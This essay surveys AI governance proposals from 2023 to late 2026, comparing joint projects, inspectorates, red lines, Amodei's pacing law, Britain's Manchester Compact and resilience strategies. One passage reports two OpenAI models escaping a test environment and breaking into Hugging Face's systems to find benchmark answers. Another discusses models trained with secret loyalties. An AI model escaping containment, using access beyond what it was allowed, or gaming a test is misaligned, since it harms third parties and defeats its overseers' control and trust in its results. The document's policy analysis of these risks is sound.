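OpenAI founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever left open the choice between a joint project and inspection in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They suggested two ways to coordinate the leading developers. Major governments could set up a project that many existing developers would join, or everyone could agree to limit how much frontier capability grows each year.

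They also expected the world to need an international agency for superintelligence, similar to the IAEA. Any project above a certain level of capability or computing power would have to accept inspections, audits and safety tests, and the agency could restrict how the developer released its models and require better security. Companies could start by following some of these rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then make them compulsory. Companies and open-source developers below the threshold would need no licences or audits.

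A limit on growth would have to cover the followers as well as the leaders. On Epoch's index, the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year and open-weight models have been about 8 points behind. If the leaders slowed to 7 points a year and the followers kept rising by 14, the followers would catch up in about 14 months. The leaders would therefore probably refuse to slow down without inspectors in the followers' data centres.

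OpenAI thought that stopping superintelligence altogether would be risky and difficult, partly because the number of developers was growing rapidly. That number has kept growing, which makes a joint project harder to assemble. An inspectorate can handle this growth more easily because it can start inspecting a new company without negotiating a merger.

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, supported the idea of an AI agency soon afterwards. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) instead predicts several institutions with overlapping work. That seems likely, because inspecting data centres, setting technical standards and controlling chip exports take different skills and suit different groups of countries.

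### Red lines first, inspectors second

Some campaigners want governments to start with a treaty that sets a few red lines for AI developers, such as a ban on letting AI improve itself without human control. Governments would then design an inspectorate to check that developers comply.

The campaigners believe the main obstacle to safe AI is a lack of enforcement and political will, so another research laboratory would help little. They think a joint project would make a big difference to safety only if the leading companies stopped competing and merged, which seems unrealistic to them because the companies' heads are fierce rivals. The kind of joint laboratory that governments might fund would, in their view, stay two or three generations behind those companies. Red lines, by contrast, already have some support. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading companies promised to define levels of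 risk they would consider intolerable, and China's premier, Li Qiang, has said that AI development must not cross a red line.

This order of events has worked before. In 1985, countries agreed in Vienna to protect the ozone layer, without committing to specific cuts in the chemicals that damaged it. The Montreal Protocol added cuts two years later, and members tightened them as the science improved. The nuclear case fits less well, because the IAEA was already 11 years old when countries signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

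Rules and inspection are also harder to separate in AI than in the ozone case. To enforce a rule against AI improving itself without human control, inspectors would need to know how much supervision counts as control. Claude, for example, led 26% of Anthropic's AI research in August while people supervised. If diplomats left that question for later, each company could decide for itself that it complied. It would be better if people who know what inspectors can measure helped governments write the rules.

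The Future of Life Institute's proposal, by Haydn Belfield, would create both a single training facility and an inspectorate. The inspectors would supervise how the facility's models were released. With only one frontier developer to watch, they would avoid the difficulty of inspecting many. But their main power, limiting chip imports, would work better on small countries than on the United States and China, which have their own chip industries.

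### One project or several

Hadshar and Davidson's comparison for Forethought is about a single Western project, not an international one, but most of their arguments apply to both.

A single project would reduce racing between Western companies, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project could still compete, and regulation could slow a race between separate companies. Competition also helps safety in some ways. Companies look for faults in one another's models, publish safety research to seem responsible, and make safer products if customers want them and can tell which products are safer.

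A single American project could either ease or intensify the race with China. If the United States pooled its chips, it might move further ahead and then be able to pause at the most dangerous stage. But China might pool its own chips in response, or try to slow the Americans down, for instance by blockading Taiwan. The American project might also be more bureaucratic and less inventive than several separate companies. And if its leaders had justified it as a way to beat China, they could find it politically impossible to pause, even with a comfortable lead.

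The security of the model weights is similarly uncertain, since a single project has fewer sites to guard but is a more valuable target. The project would get more help from the government, but serious attacks might begin earlier. It could be easier to attack if it had more staff and buildings than all the separate companies together. Governments could also require or provide strong security for several companies without merging them.

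A single project would certainly concentrate power more. No rival would have the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing. The project would have less reason to sell its best models cheaply, so the rest of the world would have weaker AI. It would also work more closely with the government, which would make it easier for a small group to take over both. Hadshar and Davidson are particularly worried about secret loyalties, where someone trains a model to serve one person while it appears to serve everybody. Fewer outsiders could discover this.

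| | One Western project | Several regulated projects |
|---|---|---|
| Racing in the West | Less | More, but regulation can reduce it |
| Racing with China | Unclear | Unclear |
| Security of the weights | Better defences, more serious attacks | Weaker defences unless governments require more |
| Concentration of power | Much higher | Lower, because companies check one another |

They tentatively conclude that centralising would probably be bad because it would concentrate power. They say this is very uncertain and that how well projects are designed matters more than how many there are. They also put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. Someone who thinks the risk is much higher might accept more concentrated power in return for a better chance of stopping in time.

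MacAskill tentatively prefers an international project when one project might become a world government, although he has grown more hesitant. His view can be reconciled with Hadshar and Davidson's because they compare one project, closely tied to the American government, with several companies that keep each other in check, whereas he compares a coalition of democracies with a single country or company that is already unchecked.

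MacAskill disagrees with Hadshar and Davidson about how well rules can restrain a powerful project. MacAskill relies on votes, shared switches and encrypted weights to prevent a takeover. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop a centralised project from ignoring such limits once it had enormous power, and haven't seen a convincing answer. Competing companies have the advantage that none can simply vote to abolish its rivals, but this advantage lasts only while their capabilities stay close.

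Hadshar and Davidson suggest ways to keep developers close in capability. Regulators could require the leader to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. They could also require it to sell other developers the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a factor of ten is about ten months of progress. The leading companies are usually much closer than that, so the rule would have little effect today, but it would start to matter if one of them pulled away. It would also put the weights of very capable models in more hands, so the buyers would need good security.

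### Government policy in late 2026

The political debate has moved towards supervising several developers, with little sign of a merger. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July 2026, asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It argues that competition prevents any company or country from slowing down alone.

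The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. They asked for the ability to slow down, not for a pause, and they disagreed about how to do it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

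A week before, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). The Decoder adds that the models targeted the company, Hugging Face, as a possible source of answers to a hacking benchmark. One of the models was still unreleased, so an agency that checked models only before release could have checked it too late to prevent the break-in.

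*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposes three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators working inside them nearly the same access as employees, as banks sometimes do with supervisors. Developers in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments while checking that they kept their promises. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, because current models are good enough to learn from.

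President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the end of September, which covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further and outlined a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the details. The law would apply only to frontier companies, and would have five main parts:

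- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block dangerous training, internal use or releases.
- Every frontier company would have outside evaluators working inside it.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait.
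- An agency would set capability thresholds that companies could cross only if their safety measures had improved enough.

The waiting period would limit the speed of an intelligence explosion. Even if a model could design its successor in a week, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait about six. But the law would cover only American companies. Chinese models trail by about 7 months on average, so in the worst case two 90-day waits would use up most of the lead. The actual loss would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait. Amodei also wants to keep chip export controls, which would slow China.

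Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy, supports most of the plan but questions how strict it would be in practice. He points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the major companies already test their models, and that a company could write a risk report that satisfied the law without being frank. Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators in but haven't given them the full access of an employee, in order to protect trade secrets. International inspectors would have an even harder time getting access, since a company might suspect them of passing its secrets to a foreign competitor.

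Regulators would also need far more staff. The American testing centre gets about $10 million a year, an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press article *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). That is about $1.7 million for each of the six American developers near the frontier, which would pay for a few expert evaluators and very little computing power.

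Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and may try to pass an AI law, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, writes that the White House may not welcome it. An international agreement looks harder still. In September, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Yet his government has agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. This is a very small step, but inspectors under any later agreement would need a similar channel.

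Britain has the most definite international plan. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announces that Britain will use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants countries to agree on four principles:

- People can control AI and step in when it goes wrong.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
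- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves good purposes, such as medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

AISI will publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The Compact includes independent checks, so it could lead to inspections, but the announcement doesn't say who would do the checks or whether anyone could stop a training run.

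The G20 includes both the United States and China, which makes it a better forum than a group of allies. But it works by consensus, so either country could weaken the text of an agreement. It is also slow. Burnham hopes for agreement at a summit in November 2027, though The Straits Times reports that he accepts the world can't wait that long to act. If open-weight models stay 4 to 8 months behind the best closed models, they will probably have passed the best closed models of December 2026 by then.

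### Preparing society first

Other researchers expect dangerous capabilities to spread whatever inspectors do. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) think highly capable models will stay widely available. They want governments to use many defences, not only safer AI systems, and to put society's resilience, which they consider the most neglected defence, at the centre. RAND's *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (2026) also makes resilience the main goal, defining it as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover.

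Kapoor and his colleagues argue that people and organisations change slowly, so new capabilities take time to transform society. This argument works well for jobs and the economy but less well for crime, because an attacker doesn't have to retrain a workforce or wait for a regulator. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an earlier essay from the same website, accepts this and bases its case on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. Governments can influence that balance through ordinary policy, such as better computer security. The essay warns that if they neglect this work, they may end up restricting models in ways that are more burdensome and less effective.

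Kapoor and colleagues are also sceptical that AI is about to take over AI research. When they gave frontier agents open-ended research projects, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. They see a growing gap between agents' performance on such work and on tasks where a computer can easily check the answer. The gap may matter less if much of AI research consists of experiments with clear scores, such as lowering a model's loss. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests as models improve, which should show whether the gap is closing.

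Unlike any plan that depends on a treaty, resilience does not require anyone else's consent. A country can improve its hospitals' computer security or its ability to make vaccines on its own, and the work remains useful if a treaty fails.

### If one developer pulled far ahead

These approaches depend to different degrees on having several developers at a similar level:

| Approach | Does it need several close developers? | Use if one pulled far ahead |
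|---|---|---|
| Hadshar and Davidson's regulated competition | Yes | Low, unless the leader has to share its models |
| International inspectorate | No, and it is easier with fewer | High, if it is already in place and can stop the leader |
| Red lines | No | The same as the inspectorate that enforces them |
| Amodei's waiting period | No | High, because it slows the leader most |
| Manchester Compact | No | Low unless members add powers of enforcement |
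| Resilience | No, but it expects capable models to be widely available | High against crime and accidents, low against the leader itself |

Amodei assumes "a sizable number of actors" that can build powerful AI. His hope that companies will copy one another's good practices depends on competition for staff and customers, but the legal parts of his plan don't require competition. A law that lets regulators block a training run would also apply to a company with no rivals, and regulators could extend that company's waiting period without worrying that a domestic competitor would overtake it.

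Inspectors inside the leading company would probably be the first outsiders to know that it had pulled ahead, since public benchmarks don't cover unreleased models. If they reported only to the American government, and it wanted to use the lead for itself, other countries might learn nothing. Those countries could protect themselves by having their own inspectors in the company. The United States has more reason to agree to that while Chinese and American companies are months apart, because it would get inspectors in Chinese data centres in return. China would have little to offer once an American company was far enough ahead to make Chinese models irrelevant.
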